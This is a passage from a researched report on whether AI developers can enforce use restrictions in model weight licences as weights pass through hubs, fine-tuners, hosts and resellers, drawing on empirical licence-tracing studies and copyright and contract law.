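# Enforcing use restrictions on licensed model weights through chains of intermediaries

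## What conditions come with model weights, and who stands between developer and user?

Companies that build AI models often publish the model file or license it to customers. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Many developers attach use conditions, which are licence terms that limit who may use a model, for what, where, or at what scale. For example, a licence may ban military use or require very large companies to get a separate deal.

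The person who uses a model has often never dealt with its developer. The weights pass through download sites, firms that modify them, companies that run them on their servers, and resellers. Whether the developer can enforce a condition on that user depends on the law, what the firms in between are willing to do, and whether anyone can detect a breach. Traders in diamonds and certain metals have had the same problem for more than twenty years, so their experience can be used to test the answer.

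### Weights, and what people make from them

*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes a model's weights as "the numerical settings a model learns during training". Anyone with the weights, some standard software and enough computing power can run the model.

Few people leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training a model a little more on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which can substantially change its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Quantising means storing each number at lower precision, which shrinks the model with some loss of quality. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, often by averaging them. An adapter is a small extra file of weights trained to work on top of a base model,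 and its publisher need not distribute the developer's file. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative model.

Distillation means training a second model on the first model's outputs so that it imitates the first. It is an awkward case because no weights change hands, and licences vary in how they treat it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the older Gemma models, count a model distilled to perform like Gemma as a derivative. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta barred people from training other models on the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but changed the rule from Llama 3.1 onwards.

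People can get access to a model in three ways. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", or license them privately to named customers under a negotiated contract. The developer or another company can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, so that customers send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. One model can be available by several of these routes, with different rules on each. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). But when Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum which rules covered a Gemma 4 project (*GEMMA API. Important question*), the reply was that Google's service terms and its Prohibited Use Policy applied, because the project reached the model through Google's servers.

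### Three kinds of condition

Prohibited uses are the conditions most people have in mind. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, keep the freedoms of an open-source licence and add an annex of banned uses, such as unlawful activity, discrimination and disinformation. The policy institute CEPA says there are usually about 13. Developers edit the template. CEPA points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, left out the usual ban on using AI in justice, policing and immigration decisions when it licensed its V3 model, and reads this as alignment with the Chinese state. Another explanation is that DeepSeek was dropping conditions generally. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, which lists the licences of models hosted on its cloud service, has DeepSeek's V3.1, V3.2 and V4 models under the MIT licence, which bans no uses.

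Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for military purposes, espionage, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure or fraud, among other uses. They also agree not to remove the model's safety measures. Meta will consider requests for exceptions from researchers, governments and others case by case.

The older Gemma terms go furthest in trying to bind people who have no direct dealings with Google. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next recipient. This is a flow-down clause, a term that obliges each recipient to impose the same conditions on the next one. Google also counts running the model for others over the internet as distribution, so the clause covers hosts too. Google further reserves the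 right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do so remotely for a copy stored on someone else's computer. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires less of distributors, who must supply a copy of the agreement but do not have to put the restrictions into their own contracts.

Other conditions limit who may use the weights, based on size or location. A company needs a separate licence from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release. This condition does not apply to companies that pass that threshold later. Meta also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union, although they may use finished products that contain one.

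Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, set its threshold much lower. Under its Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models as a service and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The exceptions are purely internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. The threshold counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates, whether or not it is related to Kimi. Interconnected, a newsletter, called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already past it.

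This was a change from Kimi K2, whose July 2025 licence was the MIT licence plus one paragraph about attribution (Willison, 2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its current flagship, in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model's download page shows a separate licence label, "kimi-k3.1-pro" (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), so a host that settled its position under the K3 licence has to check it again for K3.1 Pro.

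Notice and attribution requirements are the mildest conditions, and breaches of them are the easiest to spot. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or builds a product on it must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model trained using Llama 4 or its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. Distributors of Llama and of the older Gemma models must also include a short notice file. Moonshot requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K3" prominently on screen.

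Even these can be vague. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Duan, 2025) asks, about the equivalent clause for Kimi K2, whether Kimi is "used for" a product if someone uses it only to clean a dataset and then trains their own model on that data. It also asks what counts as a derivative work, and who counts the users when the licence allows sublicensing. Moonshot kept the phrase "is used for" in the K3 licence, which still does not define a derivative work.

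Developers have moved in different directions. Like Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, is under Apache 2.0, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. Amazon instead released Ergo, a coding model, on 1 December 2026 under its own licence, which *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as more generous than its name suggests but not open source. Google, Meta and DeepSeek have each dropped their lists of forbidden uses from recent releases. The Kimi K3 licence mainly protects Moonshot's revenue and has no such list beyond a duty to obey the law.

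### How common the conditions are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews the model cards, or documentation pages, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. Of the 500, 85.0% had an explicit licence and 61.4% had a permissive one, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). Only 106 models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

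That last figure rests on a judgement call. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would nearly double the share, to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, because someone who downloads Qwen under Apache 2.0 has no particular reason to know that the policy exists. The count also covers only lists of prohibited uses, so it excludes conditions such as Moonshot's revenue threshold. Most of the popular models come with no ban on particular uses, and because the count predates Gemma 4, the share with such a ban may well have fallen since January.

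Many people get their copy of a model from somebody other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and found a new layer of organisations that quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the final year of the data, the most-downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, which repackages models for use on personal computers, with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Individuals with no known affiliation accounted for 33.8%, about as much as China (17.1%) and the United States (15.8%) together. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a host may download a file once and serve thousands of customers from it.

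It is harder to establish how often a model descends from another derivative, because Hugging Face's records often omit what a model was made from. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to fill in such details for 2,875 heavily downloaded models. A model's ancestry can sometimes be inferred from its licences. For one model on its trial service, NVIDIA lists the service's terms, NVIDIA's own model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy.

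### The firms in between

An intermediary is anyone between the developer and the final user. An invented chain makes the kinds of intermediary easier to tell apart. Its six members are named after trees, in alphabetical order from developer to user.

Alder publishes the weights of its model, Alder-1, on Birch, a hub, under a licence that bans military use, contains a flow-down clause, requires credit to Alder, and requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Cedar, a two-person firm, downloads the model, fine-tunes it on aerial photographs, quantises the result and uploads it to Birch under a new name. Damson, a cloud company, copies Cedar's version onto its servers and sells access. Elm resells Damson's service and a dozen others under its own brand. Fir, a drone manufacturer unknown to Alder, buys from Elm and uses the model to pick out targets, perhaps without having heard of Alder.

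| Firm | Role | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Developer | People who sign up with it directly; whatever is public | The terms of its next release; whether to pursue a breach |
| Birch | Hub | Accounts, files, download counts, stated licences | Which files stay up and who may download them |
| Cedar | Fine-tuner | The weights and its own training data | The new model's behaviour, name and licence label |
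| Damson | Host | Customers, bills and, if it keeps logs, requests and answers | Which models it offers and who has an account |
| Elm | Reseller | Its own customers and the requests it forwards | Its customers' accounts; which host it buys from |
| Fir | User | Its own use | What it does with the answers |

Birch can't see what happens to the model after someone downloads it. Alder's terms are most likely to be lost at Cedar, since no technical measure forces Cedar to copy them across. Damson sees the most, but only for models that people need a host to run. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, far too large for an ordinary office computer, so most of its users will go through a host. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer is small enough for a laptop, so people can use it without anyone seeing what they do.

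A reseller like Elm would not need an agreement under the K3 licence, even though it deals with the customer, because Moonshot exempts the "mere relaying of requests" to models that others host. The chain also leaves out integrators, which build a model into a product such as a customer-service tool. Meta's 700 million user clause does not apply to anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product like this.

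Intermediaries can add conditions as well as drop them. Databricks, a data and AI platform that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with Kimi. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 contains no such ban. Alibaba Cloud only lists the upstream licence for each model and tells customers to comply with it.

### Why diamonds and minerals

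Diamond dealers and electronics companies have also tried to pass a condition along a chain of strangers. Since 2003 governments have certified rough diamonds as free of links to rebel finance, and since 2010 US law has pushed listed companies to find out whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold paid for armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. As with weights, the goods change form and hands many times, and a buyer cannot judge them by looking. Both schemes use two ideas that also apply to weights. A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a good, from its origin to the buyer. A choke point is a stage with so few firms that checking them covers most of the trade. For metals it is the smelters, which stand between a great many mines and a great many manufacturers. But Cedar can copy Alder's file for free and still have it, which it could not do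 with a diamond or a bar of tin. The mineral schemes also trace where a good has been, whereas Alder mostly wants to know what Fir will do with the weights next.

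## Do the conditions survive as a model is passed on?

The conditions mostly don't survive, at least on paper. Several research groups have compared the licences on models with the licences on what people built from them. Across hundreds of thousands of public cases, bans on particular uses almost never reach the last step. How much this matters to a developer depends on which of three failures has happened.

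In the invented chain, Alder bans military use of its model. Cedar, the fine-tuner, might leave Alder's licence text and credit out of its upload. Cedar might also put the MIT licence on its version, which replaces Alder's ban with permission for any use. Fir, the drone manufacturer, might use the model to pick out targets, which Alder prohibited. Any of these can happen without the others. If Cedar relabels the model but its only customers use it to count trees, nobody has put it to military use. Fir can still ignore Alder's terms even if Cedar copies them out in full.

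Researchers have measured missing notices and replaced terms. Nobody seems to have measured prohibited use.

### From model to model

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the licence tags in 320,065 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its parent, and the tags differed in 15.0% of pairs.

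They then counted, for each pair of licences, which one more often replaced the other, and searched for the single ordering, from replaced to replacement, that fitted as many of the changes as possible. The best ordering fitted 84% of them, whereas no ordering would fit much more than half if the changes were random. Google's Gemma terms came first, several Llama and RAIL licences came soon after, and Apache 2.0 and the GPL were further down. So when a model's licence changes, the new one usually has fewer restrictions on use. The most common replacements for the Gemma terms were Apache 2.0 and MIT.

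The overall rate of 15% covers all licences, most of them permissive ones that a fine-tuner has little reason to change, so the rate for Gemma and Llama derivatives is probably higher. A changed label also matters more at the fine-tuning stage than later in the chain, because a fine-tuner who uploads altered weights is clearly passing on the developer's work.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that about 60% had no licence in their records. Where they could trace a sequence of declared licences, 34.8% of the patterns contained an incompatible step. The most common problem was a change from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use. About a fifth of the problems were changes from a licence with AI-specific restrictions to an ordinary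 one.

### From model to application

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python projects that load models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. It found 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. The researchers ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on each project's licence and notice files and sorted the licences into categories. When a model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes the Llama and RAIL licences, the application kept a licence in that category in 0.4% of cases. For permissive licences, the figure was 91.9%.

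The 0.4% figure is weak evidence of how often developers breach model licences. Jewitt and colleagues explain that machine-learning licences commonly let an application's author choose a different licence for their own code, as long as they include the model's terms as well, so an MIT label on the application is not in itself a breach. Many of these projects also probably contain no weights, only code that names the model and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The licence is still on the model's page, and it is debatable whether the application's author has distributed the model. The figure does show that people who get a model through a public application will almost never learn its terms from that application.

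The same study counted a licence conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links, and in 85% of those conflicts a permissively licensed application used a model with a machine-learning licence. The conflict rate depends heavily on the rules used to judge compatibility. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers checked the same links against the European Commission's compatibility table, which was not built for AI licences.

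*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate of licence conflicts using different rules. It linked 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 models and the models' training datasets, and found a conflict in 52% of the 68,778 resulting chains. Its method splits each licence into 23 terms, marks each as "can", "cannot" or "must", and flags any downstream licence that is looser on any term. It therefore flags an MIT project that uses an Apache 2.0 model, a combination that most programmers would think harmless and that made up 15% of the conflicts between applications and models. Missing licences made up much of the rest. Use-restricted models can account for at most about 14% of the conflicts between applications and models, against 85% in the 2025 study, so the 52% does not measure how often someone dropped a ban on harmful uses.

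### Unknown terms that become definite

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the tracing to 232,270 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. That is ten times the 2025 figure, which came from largely the same team, but the samples differ. The 2026 sample includes only models that declare their training data, and the 4.2% covers only chains with a recognised licence at every stage. Both figures are very low. Of 321 applications with a recognised licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, 314 no longer had a machine-learning licence.

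A work with no declared licence leaves all rights with its owner by default, and 62.3% of the chains studied passed through at least one such work. Of the chains with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, and 80.3% of chains with an unlicensed model led to an application with one. For example, Meta's ConvNeXt model has an Apache 2.0 label, but someone reading it would not learn that the model was trained on ImageNet-1K, an image dataset with no declared licence. In the other direction, 24.9% of chains with a licensed model ended at an application with no licence.

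Jewitt and colleagues call this loss of licence conditions "laundering". The word suggests intent, but the data contain only licence labels, not the reasons for them. A developer who puts an MIT licence on an application may mean it to cover only their own code. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

Counting chains also gives a few popular models a lot of weight. The small text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared training datasets, nine of them unlicensed, and 1,656 applications use it. If every combination of dataset and application passed the study's filters, this model accounts for nearly 35,000 of the 232,270 chains and about a tenth of the chains with an unlicensed link.

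### Missing notices

The studies so far compare licence categories, whereas Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for the licence text and copyright notice. They audited only MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences, which require redistributors to keep both. They counted the text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it. Of 4,077 models with one of these labels, 4.2% included the licence text and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both.

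They then took the few models that had everything and checked 2,104 links from those models to applications. They searched each application's files for the model's copyright notice, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and found it in 121 cases, or 5.75%.

The search would miss a reworded notice. It also covered only files with names like LICENSE, NOTICE or README, and in a test on 380 applications, limiting the search this way missed every licence in 15% of them. Neither problem is large enough to overturn the result. The more serious doubt is again whether a program that only names a model has to include its notice.

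This audit contains no use-restricted licences, so it cannot show how often people drop a use restriction when they pass a model on. Its results are still discouraging for anyone relying on a flow-down clause, because few people even copy the copyright line, which is about the easiest duty a licence can impose.

### What public records leave out

All of these studies use public records, so they can miss some compliance. If Damson, the hosting company, has a private contract with Alder, an audit of Damson's public code will still count Alder's terms as lost. An audit would also count the Llama terms as lost if a charity has read and follows all of them but puts only the MIT license on its own code. The studies can also miss violations, since they count a company that keeps the right label while breaking the ban as a success.

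Other gaps in the data probably hide more cases where license conditions were lost. The data don't cover private code or use inside companies. The GitHub searches covered only Python files, and Jewitt and colleagues calculated that adding notebooks, a format that mixes code with notes, would have raised the number of candidate applications by 28%. Only 29.6% of the models in their February 2026 audit named a base model, and 7.1% named their training data. Some of the rest were trained from scratch, but anyone who wanted to hide where a model came from would also leave the base model field blank, so the worst offenders are likely to be missing from the data. Chae and colleagues add that "derivative" may also cover a model's outputs and systems that combine several models, and many of these would have no link to a parent model.

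None of this shows what people do with a model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) argues that tools for tracking whether users obey such clauses are "severely lacking". Scanning code can show that a project uses a restricted model, but is much less likely to show that the project breaks a restriction.

There is no estimate of how often prohibited use happens, or of whether people who never saw the terms are more likely to break them. They might be. For example, the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has a non-commercial licence, but an application on GitHub that includes it declares no licence. A business that picked up the application would get no warning that the model is licensed only for non-commercial use.

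### Why the terms disappear

Blank licence fields in model metadata are the most obvious possible cause of licence conflicts. Ajibode and colleagues trained a classifier to guess missing licences from a model's configuration file and tags. This more than doubled the number of licence chains they could trace, from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of incompatible patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. Blank fields therefore seem to hide some conflicts without being the main reason for them. This is weak evidence, though, because a classifier trained on labelled models will tend to reproduce the licensing patterns of those models.

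The design of the hubs probably matters more. GitHub projects customarily have a licence file at the top level. On Hugging Face, people choose a licence in a field on the model's documentation page, and 93.4% of the models in the February 2026 audit had no licence file. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this. Among the 15 most-followed verified organisations, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft, only 7 of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets had both the licence text and a copyright notice. A fine-tuner can't copy the licence text from the original model if its developer never supplied it.

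Automatic defaults may also contribute. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have text labelled as automatically generated. This text appears in the documentation of fine-tuned models and adapters but not of merged or quantised ones, which suggests that fine-tuning software writes it. It is unclear whether the same software also drops or replaces the licence.

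There is better evidence that people don't know the licence terms. Wang and colleagues read online discussions about licences and found that 21.1% of those about models were questions about what the licence allowed, compared with 3.6% for ordinary code. Half of the model discussions were still open after two years. The researchers also reported 60 licence conflicts to the people responsible. Eleven agreed there was a problem, nine disagreed and 40 had not answered. Six of the eleven involved AI-specific licences, and four of those six were fixed, so some people evidently hadn't known and acted once told. It is unclear whether the 40 who had not answered didn't know, didn't care or didn't see the report.

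*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines Kurdish speech models fine-tuned from F5-TTS, a speech generator. The F5-TTS code is under the MIT licence, but the weights are restricted to non-commercial use. The Kurdish models' documentation does not mention this restriction, so someone who checked only the code's licence would conclude in good faith that commercial use was allowed.

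None of these studies asked uploaders why they chose a licence. The consistent direction of the changes rules out random error as the main cause, but it could equally reflect a habit of choosing MIT or a wish to escape restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement.

Copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived software to carry the same licence, offer a partial comparison. They survived 25.3% of the steps from model to application in the 2025 tracing study and 39.0% in the July 2026 one, far more than machine-learning licences did. Jewitt and colleagues point to decades of tools and familiarity as an explanation. Part of the difference must also come from the licences themselves, because a copyleft licence requires the application to adopt its terms, while a machine-learning licence usually requires only that a copy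 be included. Habit and ignorance probably explain most of the visible loss of licences, but how much is deliberate evasion is unknown.

### Proposed remedies

Several teams have built software that checks for licence conflicts. LicenseRec, the prototype from the 2025 tracing study, found a compatible licence to recommend in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, but this figure does not measure whether anyone would adopt the licence or obey it. Wang and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to read licence texts. It had an F1 score of up to 89% on AI-specific licences, against 81% for the best earlier tool. F1 penalises both missed terms and false alarms. The new tool seems accurate enough to flag uploads for human review, but not to block them automatically.

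Filling in metadata automatically is riskier. The classifier from Ajibode and colleagues guessed the licence correctly for 74.2% of models in a held-out test. A wrong licence may be worse than a blank, because people will rely on it. The owner also chooses the licence, and a configuration file can't establish what they chose. The classifier was more accurate, at 83.2%, in identifying how a model was made from its parent, such as by fine-tuning or quantising. A hub could show guesses like these as suggestions that the uploader has to confirm, as the classifier's makers propose.

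Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show upstream licences beside a project's own label and to warn when they conflict. The SPDX and CycloneDX standards already have formats that could record a model's whole ancestry, but nothing fills them in automatically. Nobody has tested whether such warnings would change behaviour. The closest thing to a trial is the 60 reports Wang and colleagues sent to developers, eight of which led to a fix. Those reports went to active, popular projects with problems that were easy to correct, so a hub that sent warnings to everyone might lead to fixes less often. But it would reach people when they upload, before others have built on the mistake.

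To detect prohibited use itself, McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums where people can report violations, and fingerprints and watermarks that help to trace a model or its outputs. They acknowledge that viable methods are lacking, and that small developers may struggle to find out how others use their models. Alder could at best learn from a fingerprint that Fir's product contains its model, and would still have to find out whether the product was being used to count trees or to choose targets.

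## What legal hold does a developer have on someone it never dealt with?

Suppose Alder learns that Fir is using a version of Alder-1 to pick targets. Alder has no contract with Fir, Damson or Elm. If Alder published the weights, its only dependable claim is probably against Cedar, the two-person firm that downloaded them from Alder's page. Any claim further down the chain depends mostly on whether copyright protects weights, which is doubtful. A developer that licenses its weights privately and keeps them secret is in a better position. No court seems to have ruled on a breach of an open-weight licence, so lawyers must predict the outcome from older cases about software, phone listings and song lyrics.

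Cedar is the first link after Alder, Damson the second, Elm the third and Fir the fourth. Birch, the hub, only stores files.

### Does copyright protect weights?

A contract binds only the people who made it, but copyright applies to everyone. If Alder held a copyright in Alder-1, Damson would need Alder's permission to copy the file onto its servers. Cedar's MIT label would not give Damson that permission, because Cedar cannot grant rights it never had. Damson would have to accept the terms of Alder's own licence or stop copying. Open-source programmers enforce their licences against strangers in this way.

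Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that in most cases a developer cannot use copyright to enforce restrictions on a model against someone it never dealt with, because weights have no copyright. First, US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and usually refuses to treat that person as the picture's author. Henderson and Lemley see training in the same way, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Second, copyright does not cover procedures, processes or methods of operation, and they regard weights as purely functional in this sense.

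The best argument for copyright in model weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying a program's object code infringes copyright even though people can't read it, and people copy weights whole in the same way. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. This reply is strong for a model trained on scraped text by standard methods, but weaker for the later stages of training, when staff may write example answers and decide what the model should refuse. US law requires only a little creativity, and a court might find enough in those choices. Henderson and Lemley think such choices control the weights no more directly than a prompt controls a picture. That seems right for most models, but these choices probably give a developer its best chance of claiming copyright.

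A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights contain that selection. But filtering most of the public internet by automatic rules involves little creative selection, and the model would also have to be substantially similar to the dataset. A developer could also train the model to memorise text the developer owns, so that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer would try this, because authors suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their work.

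Those authors have had some success in Germany. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026), a blog post about the same court's preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 in a case involving the music generator Suno, warns companies to check whether the model file itself poses a copyright risk. Any copyright in the lyrics belongs to the songwriters, so these rulings give a developer nothing to enforce. They may also expose Cedar and Damson to copyright claims from others.

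Copyright probably does protect the software that comes with a model. But anyone can run the weights with other software, so that copyright gives Alder little control.

The position in the European Union is similar. *Licences for local AI models* (2025), by the Austrian law firm Schoenherr, explains that software earns protection only if a programmer had real creative freedom. Technical needs largely dictate a network's layout, however, and a training program sets the parameters. The EU also has a separate database right, which rewards investment instead of creativity, but it probably does not cover parameters either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that the right rewards spending on collecting existing data and not on creating new data, and training creates the parameters. The right is also open only to makers based in the EU, which would exclude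 most American and Chinese developers.

UK law looks more favourable to developers on paper. Its copyright statute covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, which describes a company training a model quite well. But British courts also require originality in a sense that assumes a human creator, and it is unclear how the two rules fit together. In December 2024 the government began a consultation that raised the possibility of abolishing the provision on computer-generated works. For Canada, Henderson and Lemley cite work by Sancho McCann that finds much the same difficulties as in the United States.

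Unfair-competition law offers another route in China. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court relied on it to rule for Douyin, the short-video company, against the firm behind the B612 camera app, which had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning photos into comic-style pictures. Douyin needed neither a copyright nor a contract with the other firm. This route might help a developer against a rival that copies its model, but it would probably not help Alder against Fir, which makes drones and does not compete with Alder.

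### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, Alder could not use it to enforce every term. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from promises (lawyers say "covenants"). A user who breaks a condition has copied without permission and infringes copyright, while one who breaks a promise has only broken a contract.

In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), Robert Jacobsen's project had published its model railway software for free under a licence that allowed copying "provided that" people kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without doing either. The trial court treated this as a breach of contract, but the appeal court held that the terms were conditions of the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement.

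In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), an appeal court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who used one infringed its copyright, since running the game copies it into the computer's memory. The court rejected this argument because it would let a software company make any conduct copyright infringement by banning it in its terms.

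Alder's ban on military use looks much more like Blizzard's ban than like Jacobsen's credit line. Redrafting it as a condition would probably not be enough, because the court in MDY also required a real connection to copyright. Copyright would therefore protect a "Built with Llama" credit better than it protects a ban on weapons. But MDY helps only licensees. If Damson copied the weights without accepting Alder's licence, the copying itself would infringe, whatever Damson's customers did with the model.

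### Who has agreed to the terms?

Without copyright, Alder needs a contract. US courts generally enforce terms that a person had to click to accept, and generally don't enforce terms that are only posted on a website. A notice beside a button, saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms, falls in between. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image generators, require a click before people can download from their official pages. If Cedar clicked to accept Alder's terms, Alder has a contract with Cedar.

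Damson got its copy from Cedar without clicking to accept any terms. Schoenherr points out that under Austrian law, anyone trying to enforce the terms would have to prove that a contract exists, and a user has little reason to admit to one.

A party normally needs privity, a direct contractual relation, to sue on a contract. Licences try to get round this in two ways. One is the flow-down clause, which requires each licensee to put the same terms in the next licence, so that each contract in the chain binds its own two parties. If Damson breaks its promise, Cedar can sue, but may not want to sue its own customer. If Cedar leaves the clause out, Alder can sue Cedar, but Damson has promised nothing to anyone. Since hardly anyone copies the terms into the next licence, the chain will usually break early.

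The other way is for the developer to license every recipient directly. Under the GPL, each person who receives a program automatically receives a licence from its original author, no matter who handed over the copy. Llama's licence is similar in that distributors pass on Meta's agreement, which says that anyone who uses the model accepts it. A direct licence does not depend on Cedar writing a good contract. But a stranger has a reason to accept the GPL only because copying the program without a licence would infringe copyright. If weights have no copyright, Damson needs no permission and can say that it never accepted the offer. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about open-weight licences in general, which rely on a threat to withdraw permission that the user may not need.

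Google's older Gemma terms include a flow-down clause and also declare that anyone who uses the model agrees to the terms. The declaration is weak against someone who never saw it.

### Can Alder enforce someone else's contract?

The law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract made for their benefit, so Alder might try to enforce Damson's promise to Cedar. In California, the outsider must show that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue fits what the parties expected. English law has had a simpler test since 1999. An outsider can sue if the contract says so, or if a term is meant to benefit them and identifies them.

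The most closely watched test is Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio, although there a customer is suing a distributor, rather than a developer suing a user. The Conservancy, a US free-software non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software on it under version 2 of the GPL. That licence requires anyone who distributes the program to supply the source code or offer it to "any third party" (quoted in Orange County Superior Court, 2025). The Conservancy says that Vizio did not properly supply the code, and it sued as a customer in 2021. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought all the earlier US cases about this version of the GPL. In the talk *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, the Conservancy's speaker argues that Vizio's contract with the software's authors entitles the television's buyer to the code.

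Vizio first had the case moved to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence and not a contract. A federal judge rejected that view and sent the case back to state court, according to LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022). In December 2025, Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) announced that the state judge was inclined to find a direct contract, because a Conservancy staff member had accepted Vizio's offer of source code. The judge was inclined to reject the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds.

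*When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that in February 2026 the judge found the facts were in dispute and sent both arguments to a trial due in August. There seems to be no public report of a verdict as of early December.

In a discussion of the case on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, readers argued over a public statement by the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, that only the copyright owner can sue over breaches. Such statements are evidence of a licence's purpose. A developer that wants to enforce contracts further down the chain should therefore state that intention in its licence and require every later contract to name it as someone who can sue. The Gemma terms require an "enforceable provision" but do not specify that Google must be able to enforce it.

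However well drafted, a clause would bind Damson only if Cedar had included it. Alder might also sue Damson for deliberately causing Cedar to break its contract, but only if Damson knew about the contract and helped cause the breach. A host that found a model on Birch under an MIT label did not know about the contract or help cause the breach.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract claims in the US arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright. To decide whether a contract claim is pre-empted, most courts ask whether it has an extra element that makes it a different kind of claim from a copyright claim.

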